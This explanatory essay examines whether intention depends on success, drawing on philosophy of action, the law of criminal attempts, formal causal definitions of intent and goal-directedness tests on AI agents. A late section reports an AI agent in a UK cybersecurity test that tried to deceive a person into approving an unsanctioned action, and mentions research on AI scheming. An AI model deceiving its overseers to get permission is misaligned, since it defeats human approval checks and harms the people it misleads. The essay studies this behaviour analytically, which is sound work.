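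On Parsons's account, which doesn't use other possible worlds, an event can "hold", or be under way, without ever "culminating". "She was crossing the street" requires only that a crossing was under way, while "she crossed the street" requires one that culminated. But Parsons also claims that if someone is building a house, there is a house that she is building. If she dies with a quarter of it built, he says, that quarter is an unfinished house. He points out that tourists in California visit the house that Jack London was building when he died, and call it a house.

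Landman's hard case for Parsons's account is a god who is creating a unicorn through a long ritual that ends with the animal appearing in a flash. If the god changes his mind before the flash, there isn't even part of a unicorn. The account also doesn't explain why a crossing is under way in one of the two Atlantic stories but not in the other.

Bar-Asher Siegal and Nadathur suggest comparing what has happened so far with the steps of a realistic procedure for reaching the result. Benny had carried out the first steps of an ultramarathon. A five-year-old with a spade is not digging a hole to China, because there is no realistic procedure for doing so. The agent's intentions can help show which procedure she is following, but they do not make it realistic. The account explains Benny's case well, but we need another reason to deny that the swimmer who sank was crossing the Atlantic. Perhaps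 the difference is that other people do finish ultramarathons.

### What someone is doing and what she intends

The example of the miraculous swimmer suggests that later events can affect what someone was truly doing earlier. Intentions don't seem to depend on later events in this way. Zucchi discusses Leo, who leaves Turin by car intending to visit a French town. At three o'clock he still hasn't chosen between Nice, Lyon and Aix. Later he chooses Nice and drives there. Looking back, we can say that he was driving to Nice at three without knowing it, but we can't say that he intended to drive there at that time.

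The same is true if Leo boards a flight to London and hijackers take it to Havana. People can accept "he was flying to Havana" as a description of the first hour, even though he never intended to go there. The outcome changes only how we can describe his journey, so evidence about the phrase "was doing" can't show that intentions depend on outcomes.

The argument that an intention doesn't depend on how the action turns out involves two agents who differ only in luck. Suppose Ana and Bea are waiters in identical restaurants, each carrying soup to a table.

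1. Up to a certain moment, Ana and Bea have the same beliefs, desires and plans, and have made the same movements in the same surroundings.
2. After that moment, Ana reaches her table. A child runs into Bea, and her soup lands on the floor.
3. What someone intends at a given moment depends only on how things are with her, and around her, up to that moment.
4. So at that moment Ana and Bea had the same intention, which was to serve the soup.
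5. Only Ana served it.
6. So someone can intend to serve soup whether or not the soup gets served.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and there seem to be good reasons to keep it. One way to reject it is to treat intention like the swimmer's crossing, as something that later events help determine. But then Bea could not know what she intended until the child had or hadn't appeared. Her intention also could not explain why she was walking towards the table, since a later collision can't explain an earlier step.

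Another objection is that intentions are partly about particular things, which is true. Ana intends to serve the bowl in her hands and Bea intends to serve a different bowl, so they share a kind of intention rather than exactly the same one. This is why the premise includes the agent's surroundings as well as her mind. But this difference does not make either intention depend on the future.

The conclusion is also limited to intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes an intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. Bea intended to serve the soup, and she walked across the room with that intention, but only Ana served soup intentionally, because only Ana served any. If we ask whether "intent" depends on the outcome without saying which of these we mean, both answers can look right. (Whether people let outcomes sway their judgments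 of intention is a separate question, for experiments.)

### The outcome that would count as success

People often confuse two claims about intentions and outcomes. The first is that whether someone has an intention depends on what actually happens. The second is that what she intends depends on what would count as success. The argument about Ana and Bea is evidence against the first claim but relies on the second, since we could not describe Bea's intention without mentioning served soup.

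The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew a similar distinction in *Intention* (1957), using the example of a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. Michael Thompson (1998) explains the difference between the two lists in his entry on Anscombe in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. When a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it.

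Let $S$ be the set of outcomes that would satisfy an intention, and $o$ the outcome that occurs. The action succeeds if $o \in S$. Ana and Bea have the same $S$ but different $o$. If Bea had meant to spill the soup, $S$ would have been different, and the same collision would have given her what she wanted. An attempt fails when $o$ lies outside $S$, so the idea of a failed attempt makes no sense if we have to infer $S$ from $o$.

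The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a practical way of finding $S$ in *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). We can test whether someone intends a result by asking whether her action would have failed if that result had not come about. Bea may know that her shoes wear down the carpet, but her trip would not fail if they didn't, so by this test she does not intend the wear. The test concerns an imagined outcome, so we can use it before anything has happened.

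An agent can succeed in this sense without reaching the natural end of the action. Benny intended to run as far as he could, so when he collapsed before finishing his ultramarathon, he had done roughly what he intended. An observer who assumed that every runner intended to finish would wrongly count his run as a failed attempt.

### Actions as parts of larger actions

The argument about Ana and Bea describes their minds and their movements separately, which Anscombe thought was the wrong way to understand action. In her best-known example, a man works a pump that sends poisoned water to a house. He is moving his arm because he is pumping, pumping because he is filling the house's tank, and filling the tank because he is poisoning the people inside. Each explanation places what he is doing within something larger that he is also doing. Thompson notes that the man would reason in the reverse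 order, from his end to the means.

Thompson developed the idea in *Life and Action* (2008). When someone says that she is breaking eggs because she is making an omelette, she explains what she is doing by citing a larger action already in progress, not a desire or any other mental state. On Thompson's view, "because I intend to make an omelette" is the same kind of explanation, suited to a stage when less of the omelette-making has happened. Breaking an egg for an omelette and breaking one for a cake can involve the same movements, but they are parts of different actions.

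The process view explains each part of an action through the whole, but this doesn't make intention depend on the outcome, because the whole need never be completed. Before the child ran into her, Bea was in the middle of serving soup, just as Ana was. So on this view too, Bea intended to serve the soup, although the view rejects the picture of a mental state behind the movement. It adds that we can't tell what she intends from one movement by itself.

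The view is most persuasive when an action is well under way. It is less persuasive for someone who intends to visit Rome next year and has done nothing about it, because the view implies that she is already, in some thin sense, on her way to visiting Rome. Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984) starts from intentions about the future, which he thinks are the best guide to what intentions are because people use them to coordinate what they do over time. He admits that it sounds odd for a driver who is turning the key to say that she intends to start the car, but he still thinks she has an intention, which she can have whether or not the car starts.

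### Intending without knowing, and trying without intending

Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. Donald Davidson replied in *Intending* (1978) with the example of a man who presses hard on a sheet of paper to make ten carbon copies at once. The man doubts that the pressure reaches the tenth sheet. If it does, he is intentionally making ten copies without knowing it, and if it doesn't, he was still trying to make ten. So he can act with the intention of making ten copies without knowing, or even believing, that he is succeeding.

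Thompson answered in 2011 that, in practice, a man making copies would check the last sheet and, if it was blank, press again. As long as he is prepared to do that, he can know that he is making ten copies even if his first attempt leaves a sheet blank, just as a pedestrian can know that she is crossing the street before she reaches the middle. This is a good answer for actions that allow a second attempt, but Davidson's point seems to stand if the man has one sheet, one stroke and no chance to check.

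Bratman used a different example to separate trying for something from intending it. He was arguing against what he calls the Simple View, that anyone who does something intentionally must have intended to do that very thing. In the first of the example's three stages, he plays a difficult video game in which he has to guide a missile to a target. He doubts he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill. He has hit it intentionally, so according to the Simple View he also intended to hit it, which is plausible enough.

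In the second stage he plays two such games at once, one with each hand, and hits only the first target. He tried equally hard at both, so if he intended to hit the first, he also intended to hit the second. In the third stage he knows the games are linked. If he is about to hit both targets, the machines shut down, so he can hit either target but never both. He still gets a reward for hitting one.

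Playing both games can be sensible. If he has a 30% chance at each target, independently, he will hit exactly one of them 42% of the time, against 30% if he plays a single game. If he hits the first, he has hit it intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. By symmetry, he also intended to hit the second, even though he knew he could not hit both. Bratman thinks that this would be irrational, because an agent's intentions have to form a plan that could be carried out if the agent's beliefs are true. Desires don't have to fit together in this way, so a person can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is only time for one.

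Since the player is not irrational, Bratman concludes that he did not intend to hit either target. In Bratman's view, the player intended something else, such as to try for each, and that was enough to make hitting one of them intentional. Hugh McCann objected in 1986 that if intending two incompatible things is irrational, trying for both should be just as irrational, so calling the player's attitude "trying" gains nothing. Bratman could reply that trying for two things can be a good way to get one of them, whereas a plan to bring about both is useless.

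An observer who sees the player steering two missiles can therefore be sure what he is trying to hit without being sure what he intends to hit. The difference affects what the player will do next. Someone who intended to hit the first target would have reason to stop aiming at the second, because continuing could shut down the machines.

### How courts judge an unfinished crime

Courts often have to decide what someone intended when the intended result never happened. In England and Wales, under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, a person is guilty of an attempt if he intends to commit an offence and does something "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), which the institute adopted in 1962 and many American states have drawn on, instead requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step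 must also be "strongly corroborative" of the person's criminal purpose (reprinted in Open Casebook).

According to a treatise chapter, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, the older American test depended on how much the person still had to do, whereas the code's test depends on how much she has already done. The code's test makes it easier to convict someone early. Its list of possible substantial steps includes lying in wait for a victim and scouting the place where the crime is to happen.

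English courts have often drawn the line later. In *R v Geddes* (1996), staff found a man in the boys' toilets at a school, where he left a rucksack containing a large knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal had little doubt about what he intended, but it quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had never approached or spoken to a pupil. In *R v Jones* (1990), by contrast, a man got into his rival's car and pointed a loaded shotgun at him. He was guilty of attempted murder, although he still had to release the safety catch and pull the trigger.

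A New Zealand court said that clear intent does not turn preparation into an attempt, but that a court can classify an act with more certainty if it knows the plan the act belongs to, according to an update to a criminal law textbook (Oxford University Press, 2018). This resembles Thompson's point about the eggs. Buying rope is the same movement whether the buyer wants to tie up a boat or a child, and only the plan shows how far she has got in carrying it out.

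Impossible attempts show most clearly that intention in law depends on what would have counted as success. Under the English act, a person can be guilty of an attempt even though the facts make the offence impossible, and the court judges his intention by the facts "as he believed them to be". In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a man admitted dealing with what he believed was heroin or cannabis, but the powder was a harmless vegetable substance like snuff. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for an attempt, overruling its own decision from a year before.

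The rule covers mistakes about facts but not mistakes about the law. Suppose a traveller hides a cheese in her luggage because she wrongly thinks that importing cheese is a crime. Her only mistake is about the law. She intended to break the law, but she did not attempt an offence, because importing cheese is legal.

Under the Model Penal Code, a person can also be guilty of an attempt without intending the result. According to Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code (MPC) 5.01 Criminal Attempt*, where a crime requires a particular result, it is enough that she did her part believing that it would cause that result. Suppose someone plants a bomb on a plane to claim insurance on the cargo, believing that the explosion will kill the crew, and the bomb fails to explode. By Duff's test she did not intend the deaths, since her scheme would not have failed if the crew had survived. Under the code she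 can still be guilty of attempted murder.

### Giving up before the end

Someone who changes her mind after a substantial step towards a crime had a criminal intention and then dropped it. She still had the intention, which is why English law gives her no defence once she has gone beyond mere preparation, though a judge may reduce her sentence. The Model Penal Code allows a defence if she abandons the crime completely and voluntarily. The usual reasons are that the defence gives people an incentive to stop and that someone who stops of her own accord is probably less dangerous, neither of which implies that she never had the intention.

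A change of mind is not voluntary if it comes from a new fear of being caught or from finding the crime harder than expected, and it is not complete if the person has only decided to wait for a better moment or choose another victim. Open Casebook's *Inchoate Offenses* gives students a case to test these rules. Two people go to rob a bank, find it too crowded and put off the robbery until the next day. The following day they sit outside in their car, agree that they should change their ways, and are about to leave when the FBI arrests them.

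On the first day they only postponed the robbery, so the defence would fail. On the second day it could succeed, provided that they had not noticed the agents. On both days, an observer who saw only their movements would have seen two people leave a bank without robbing it. The court has to find out why they left, because that shows whether they still intended to come back.

### Should failure reduce the punishment?

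Many legal systems punish failed attempts less than completed crimes. California, for example, generally halves the prison term for an attempt. The Model Penal Code grades attempts the same as completed crimes, except for the most serious felonies. In England and Wales the maximum sentence is usually the same for both, though a life sentence is mandatory for murder but not for attempted murder.

In one of Thomas Nagel's examples, two people shoot to kill with the same intentions, but a bird flies into the path of one bullet, so one shooter is guilty of murder and the other of attempted murder. This difference is hard to justify if blame depends only on what people intend and control. Nagel and Bernard Williams called this the problem of moral luck in 1976.

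David Lewis argued in 1989 that punishing failed murder attempts more lightly than successful ones works like a hidden lottery. Everyone who tries to kill risks the heavier sentence, and chance decides who receives it. He asked whether it would be any less just to convict a gunman who kills and one who fails of the same crime, then have them draw straws for their punishment. Lewis was not sure that the present practice is just, but he thought that anyone who accepts it has no obvious reason to reject the open lottery.

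In *Criminal Attempts* (1996), Duff defended punishing failed attempts less severely than completed crimes. He thinks that punishment communicates a judgment about what a person did, and killing someone is worse than shooting and missing. A lighter sentence can also express relief that nobody died, which the gunman ought to feel too. This argument does not require the two gunmen to have had different intentions. Gideon Yaffe, in *Attempts* (2010), argues that if the state may legitimately punish some kind of conduct, it may also punish trying to engage in it, because someone who tries is already committed to everything that makes the conduct a crime. That supports punishing attempts, but does not by itself show that the punishments should be equal.

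Both sides can therefore accept that intention does not depend on the outcome. They disagree about whether punishment should also depend on other things, such as the harm done. A rule that gives lighter sentences for failed attempts is not evidence that the people who failed intended less.

One reason for leniency towards someone the police stop early does concern intention. A gunman who fired and missed had no chance left to change his mind, while a man arrested on his way to the victim's house might still have turned back. His intention when he was arrested may have been just as real, but nobody can know whether it would have lasted until he reached the door.

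## Can intent be defined formally without a completed outcome?

Several researchers have written definitions of intent that are precise enough to apply to a computer program. Like the law of attempts, these definitions depend on what the agent expected, so an agent can intend an outcome that never happens. The definitions differ more in how they treat side effects.

Suppose a waiter presses a button to open an automatic door. The door is jammed shut, but the button also rings a bell in the kitchen. A definition of intent should let us determine whether she intended to open the door and whether she intended to ring the bell.

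### The door as a causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with equations that show how each depends on the others. This example needs four: whether she presses the button ($P$), whether the door is jammed ($J$), whether the door opens ($D$) and whether the bell rings ($B$). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

$$D = P(1-J), \qquad B = P$$

$J$ has no equation because its causes lie outside the model. A setting is a choice of values for all such outside factors, so the model has one setting with a jam and one without.

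To work out what would happen if someone propped the door open, we replace the equation for $D$ with $D = 1$ and leave the other equation alone. This is called an intervention. Learning that the door is open is different, because it would be evidence that the waiter had pressed the button.

Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of a jam. She assigns a utility of 10 to an open door, −1 to pressing the button, and 0 to the bell. The expected utility of pressing is 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 0 for doing nothing.

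### Would she act if it made no difference?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. Let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of her action $a$. For a set of variables $Y$, let $EU(a'; Y_a)$ be the expected utility of an alternative $a'$ if the variables in $Y$ still took the values that $a$ would have given them. She intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set $Y$ for which

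$$EU(a) \le \max_{a'} EU(a'; Y_a)$$

and no smaller set inside $Y$ satisfies the same condition.

If the door were going to open whenever pressing would have opened it, doing nothing would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than 8, so the waiter intends to affect the door. If only the bell were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0, and she would press. Guaranteeing both would also satisfy the inequality, but guaranteeing the door alone is enough, so she does not intend to affect the bell.

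To intend a particular outcome, she must also think it possible and value it at least as much as any other outcome she thinks possible for that variable. The door's opening meets both conditions, so she intended to open it even though it jammed.

The result would be the same if she thought the button worked only 30% of the time, since pressing it would still be worth 2. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "hopes" can sound better than "intends" when success is this uncertain, as when a doctor performs an operation that has a 30% chance of curing a patient.

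The answer can also depend on which alternatives we consider. Suppose a second, silent button opens the same door with the same effort, and the bell is worth half a point to the waiter. If we compare pressing the first button only with doing nothing, she intends to affect only the door. If we compare it only with pressing the silent button, she intends to affect only the bell, because the door would open either way. If we include both alternatives, she intends to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example with two jobs and accept that people may disagree about the right model.

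### Side effects in a legal definition

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, works from criminal law instead. An agent directly intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. The agent could have acted differently.
2. It is able to observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. Either it aims at the result, or by its own estimate some alternative was less likely to cause it.

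The waiter meets all four conditions for intending to open the door. Ashton explicitly requires that intent not depend on success. This matches how English law treats impossible attempts. Someone who puts a fake bomb on a plane, believing it is real, has the same intent as if it were real.

Read literally, the fourth condition means that the waiter also directly intends to ring the bell, because doing nothing was less likely to ring it. Ashton defends this part by noting that courts infer people's aims from what they choose to do, as when someone fires a loaded gun at another person's head. But read this way, the condition would make almost every foreseen side effect directly intended, even though he has a separate category for those.

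That category is oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if it intends some other result and is almost certain that the side effect will follow from the action or the intended result. If the waiter knows about the bell, she obliquely intends to ring it. She would still have this intent if the bell were wired to the door and stayed silent because of the jam, since she expected it to ring if the door opened. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), Ashton adds this category to two definitions based on what the agent would otherwise have done.

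### Intending an outcome in some circumstances

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, revise Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition because under it an agent can count as intending things it cannot influence. In their example, a program recommends videos and earns a reward whenever the user keeps watching. If the best outcome for the program is that the user falls asleep with the app running, the older definition implies that the program intends only this, even though it cannot make the user fall asleep.

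Their definition therefore concerns outcomes in particular settings. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\hat\pi$ an alternative. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if the outcome belongs to a set $Y$, and the setting to a collection $W$, for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi|W}]$$

and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ will do. On the right, the outcomes in $Y$ take the values that $\pi$ would have given them, but only in the settings in $W$.

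Guaranteeing that the door opens in the setting without a jam is enough to make doing nothing worth 9, so the waiter intends to open the door in that setting. In the jammed setting the door stays shut whatever she does, so she does not intentionally cause anything to happen to it. This fits the distinction between acting with an intention and doing something intentionally. Her intention in pressing depends on the settings she considered possible rather than the one she was in.

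| Definition | Did she intend to open the door? | Did she intend to ring the bell? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes | No | Her beliefs and utilities |
| Ashton, direct intent | Yes | Yes, read literally | Her beliefs, and her aim or the alternatives she had |
| Ashton, oblique intent | Not needed, since she aimed at it | Yes, if she knew it would ring | Her belief about the side effect |
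| Ward and colleagues | Yes, in the setting without a jam | No | Her beliefs and utilities |

All of these definitions can therefore apply when the agent achieves nothing. But they require information about the agent's beliefs, and usually its utilities, that a film of one press does not contain.

### Changing what the button does

Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural definition that doesn't require this information. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this agrees with their other definition if the agent chooses the best policy after every change and departs from its usual alternative only when it strictly gains by doing so.

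The table shows what three waiters would do if they knew about each change.

| Change | Wants the door open | Wants the bell to ring | Presses from fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Presses | Presses | Presses |
| Someone is holding the door open | Doesn't press | Presses | Presses |
| The button no longer opens the door | Doesn't press | Presses | Presses |
| The button no longer rings the bell | Presses | Doesn't press | Presses |

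An observer who sees only the first row cannot tell them apart. The jam breaks the connection between the button and the door, as in the third row, but the waiter doesn't know about it, so her first press is not a test. Her next action is more informative. If she tries the handle, she probably wants the door open, but if she walks away satisfied after the bell rings, she may have wanted only the bell.

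In practice, an experimenter can't try every change. With ten possible outcomes, there are 1,023 combinations of outcomes to guarantee. A change can also affect more than the outcome it is meant to guarantee.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to programs that play CoinRun, a game in which the player must collect a coin. One program was trained with the coin always at the far end of the level. When researchers later put the coin directly in front of it, the program still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change course, which suggests it intended to collect them.

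They also tested GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him.

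Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the extra sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the extra sentence changed more than whether the user had the knowledge. These were also single demonstrations, and the researchers assumed that a different reply meant a different policy. Inferring intent from such a change in behaviour would also imply that a thermostat intends to warm a room, because it turns the heating off when someone lights a fire.

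### How goal-directed is the behaviour?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat is not an agent by this definition, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. The thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler.

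In one example, a mouse is on a patch of ice with cheese to one side. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. If the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, going right gives the mouse a 70% chance of getting it and going left a 30% chance. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, or the mouse slips 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns about the change and switches direction is an agent.

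This gives a yes or no, whereas MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. They compare how well two models predict the behaviour. One is a Boltzmann-rational agent with that goal, and the other chooses at random. For a single decision with $n$ options, the score is

$$\max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(a \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

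where the average is over the system's actual behaviour and $\beta$ takes whatever value predicts it best. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average log-probability of its choices is −0.50 under the best goal-directed model and −0.69 under the random one, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does one that always goes away from it, because the measure doesn't distinguish between pursuing a goal and consistently working against it.

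A more serious limitation for unfinished behaviour is that a system always scores zero on the measure for a goal it cannot affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. If the door is permanently jammed, the waiter scores zero for trying to open it, however persistently she presses the button. Under the definitions based on her beliefs, she would still intend to open it.

Success at an easy task also provides little evidence of a goal. Enlarging the target area in a small grid world lowered the score of the best policy for reaching it, because more policies would have done well. The measure also requires running various policies in the environment, so we can't calculate it from a recording alone. The choice of outcomes matters too, because a language model that always gives the same reply can get a maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that text, which is not very informative.

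### Tests on language models

A language model that fails a task may lack the ability rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far models use the abilities they have on tasks that require several abilities at once. Most of the models tested from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed by this measure. Models have advanced a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for current ones.

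*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines changes to the environment with a search for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required intermediate goals. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour, so someone who saw only one of its detours might mistake such a cue for the agent's goal.

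Language models often write down a plan before they act. The plan need not control what the model does, although it seems to offer the direct evidence of intention that a film of the waiter lacks. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) tests for this control by altering records such as plans and memories and checking whether the agent's choice among six actions changes as expected. The prompt doesn't reveal the expected action, so the agent can't copy it. A positive result would show that the record affects the choice, but the paper does not claim that such a result reveals a psychological state.

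### Habits, changed goals and shared means

Suppose the waiter presses the button from habit whenever she sees the door closed, without thinking about what is behind it. If pressing is also her best option, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that she intends to open the door, because the definition depends on her beliefs and values but not on whether they made her press. The behavioural test correctly implies that she doesn't intend to open it, since she would press even if she knew the button was disconnected.

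However, the waiter may have formed the habit because the button used to open the door. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case in reinforcement learning. A trained policy that can no longer learn usually won't adapt to a change, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the change had come earlier. On their account, the agent is the policy together with its training process. This explains what the habit is for but does not show that the waiter had a plan when she pressed the button.

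A change of goal causes a different problem. If she presses the button to serve lunch and then hears that the guests have left, her later actions are poor evidence of what she intended when she pressed it. Ashton therefore requires a definition under which intent is judged at the moment of action. A measure that assumes one goal throughout can miss such a change. Suppose a mouse moves towards the cheese on ten trips, then loses its appetite and moves away from it on the next ten. Either half would score 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but all twenty trips together would score 0.

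An action can also serve several ends. Suppose opening the door lets the waiter serve lunch, worth 6 to her, and lets in a breeze, worth 4. If lunch were guaranteed anyway, she would still open the door for the breeze, and vice versa. Testing each outcome separately would therefore lead us to conclude that she intended neither. The formal definitions avoid this by allowing sets of outcomes. If both were guaranteed, she would not open the door, so she intends both.

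But sets don't help if the waiter values the open door itself at 4 and the lunch that depends on it at 6. Guaranteeing the open door also guarantees lunch, so the door alone is a sufficient set, and no minimal set includes lunch. The definition then implies that she doesn't intend to serve lunch, which is absurd. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a student who values both good grades and the job they lead to, and solve the problem by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment. We could similarly separate the waiter's pleasure in the open door from the door itself, but then the definition gives the right answer only if someone notices that the first model was wrong.

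Finally, a system may stop for reasons unrelated to any goal. Suppose a robot always presses the button three times and then stops. If an experimenter opens the door just after the third press, the robot will seem to have stopped because it reached its goal. To rule this out, the experimenter needs a comparison run in which the door stays shut.

Under Ashton's definition, an agent intends a result of its future actions only if it is already committed to taking those actions when the occasion arises. If someone switches off a robot partway through a task, but the robot would have stopped before the last step anyway, then it was not committed to that step and did not intend its result. Ashton suggests that commitment may be easier to establish for a program with a fixed policy than for a person, because we may be able to examine how the program works.

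### An attempt that a person refused to complete

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an AI agent had tried to do something unsanctioned during a cybersecurity test. The agent tried to deceive a person into giving the approval it needed, but the person refused, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Under all the definitions based on the agent's expectations, the refusal, like the jam in the door, prevented the outcome but has no bearing on whether the agent intended it.

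Press accounts differ on how the institute described the deception. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the institute considered it an unintentional by-product of the agents following instructions. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports more cautiously that the deception appeared while the agent was persistently looking for ways to complete its task.

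The agent could have intended to deceive someone as a means to an end, even if nobody told it to. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man who wanted to expose corruption bribed a mayor. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, although that was not his ultimate purpose. Ward and colleagues' definition of intent also covers steps an agent takes because they help it reach its final goal.

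To apply their test, researchers would have to run the agent again with the approval guaranteed and see whether it still deceived people. If it stopped, that would be evidence that it had deceived them to get the approval. The institute ran the challenge 122 times and found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten runs. These figures measure how often such actions occurred in that test, not what any agent was trying to achieve.

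### Does talk of intent outrun the evidence?

Researchers at the same institute had warned a year earlier against reading too much into such behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare 1970s attempts to teach language to apes with research into whether AI systems "scheme", or covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not want. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

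The formal definitions address part of this criticism because they specify what would count as evidence of intent, and controlled changes to the environment can replace anecdotes. But Ward and colleagues' conversations with GPT-4 are close to anecdotes, and the translation example shows how easily a change can mislead. Their proof also assumes that the agent responds optimally to every change, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far this is true of language models.

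The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues base their measure on this idea. If a goal predicts a program's choices much better than chance, attributing that goal to it is useful, whatever is going on inside it. This standard is modest because it requires no evidence of a commitment like the waiter's decision to serve lunch. A goal that predicts behaviour on one set of tasks may fail to predict it on others, as the CoinRun programs showed.

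Researchers can also use mental terms in a restricted sense. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which studies agents in a simple grid world, uses "belief" and "commitment" only as labels for behaviour and internal representations that it measures. This avoids claiming that the agents have minds like ours, as long as readers remember the restriction. Otherwise, someone who reads that a program was "committed" to a plan may expect it to persist after a setback as a person would, even if the experiment never tested this.

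## How do learned reward models differ from people attributing intentions?

A reward model that scores only states and actions can't distinguish someone who failed from someone who never tried, if both did the same things. Suppose two waiters are filmed separately as each carries a tray to a closed door, pushes it three times and goes back to the kitchen, and the two films match frame by frame. One waiter couldn't open the door, while the other didn't want to serve the table and pushed only for show.

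1. The model's score depends only on the states and actions in the record.
2. The two records contain the same states and actions.
3. So the model gives both waiters the same score.
4. One waiter was trying to open the door and the other was not.
5. So the score can't tell us which of them was trying.

The second premise is the easiest to question, because real records seldom match exactly. The chimpanzees who reacted differently to unwilling and unable humans could see differences in how those humans moved. A record of how hard each waiter pushed might also distinguish the waiters. If we counted a waiter's beliefs and wishes as part of the state, the two records could never match, but someone would have to work out what each waiter wanted before the model could score anything.

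A person who saw only the films couldn't tell the waiters apart either. But if she knows that the first has served forty tables today and the second has twice refused to serve this one, she will probably think only the first was trying. A program can do something similar by inferring a separate reward function for each waiter from their other trips. The argument therefore applies to learned reward models used as fixed scoring rules, which is how engineers normally use them, but not to all inference from behaviour.

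Giving the model more information also helps. If the first waiter says "It's locked", a model that reads speech receives different inputs for the two waiters and can score them differently. It might also receive a list of locked doors or, if the agent is a language model, the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. The model still has to learn from examples in which judges made the distinction. And once words affect the score, an agent trained to raise its score can gain by choosing its words, just as the second waiter can also say "It's locked".

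### What a score leaves out

Someone who thinks a waiter means to serve lunch at table 4 attributes to her a mental state whose content determines what counts as success, so taking the lunch to table 5 would be a mistake. A learned reward model might give her trip a score of 7, but that score doesn't specify what she meant to do. The whole reward function is more informative, because we can look for the states it rewards most, but it can still fail to identify her goal. For example, if guests always see their lunch arrive, a function that rewards lunch being on the table and one that rewards guests seeing it served give every trip the same score. A person would usually also attribute beliefs to the waiter, such as that the door is unlocked, and expect her to persist for a while, but a reward function includes neither the beliefs nor the expected persistence.

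A reward model may also represent the preferences of someone other than the agent. A person who watches a thief open a safe can recognise his goal and disapprove of it. A reward model trained on that person's approval will give the thief a low score, and we can't recover his goal from the score. Nikulkov (2026) notes in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that the preferences used in training language models usually come from human annotators, a carefully prompted language model or both.

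People can also look for the evidence they need. Someone who doubts the waiter can try the door handle, ask a colleague or wait to see what she does next. A reward model has only the inputs its designers chose, and its training data determine which of those inputs it relies on. If all the waiters in the training films who really tried but failed wore aprons, the model might treat an apron as a sign of effort.

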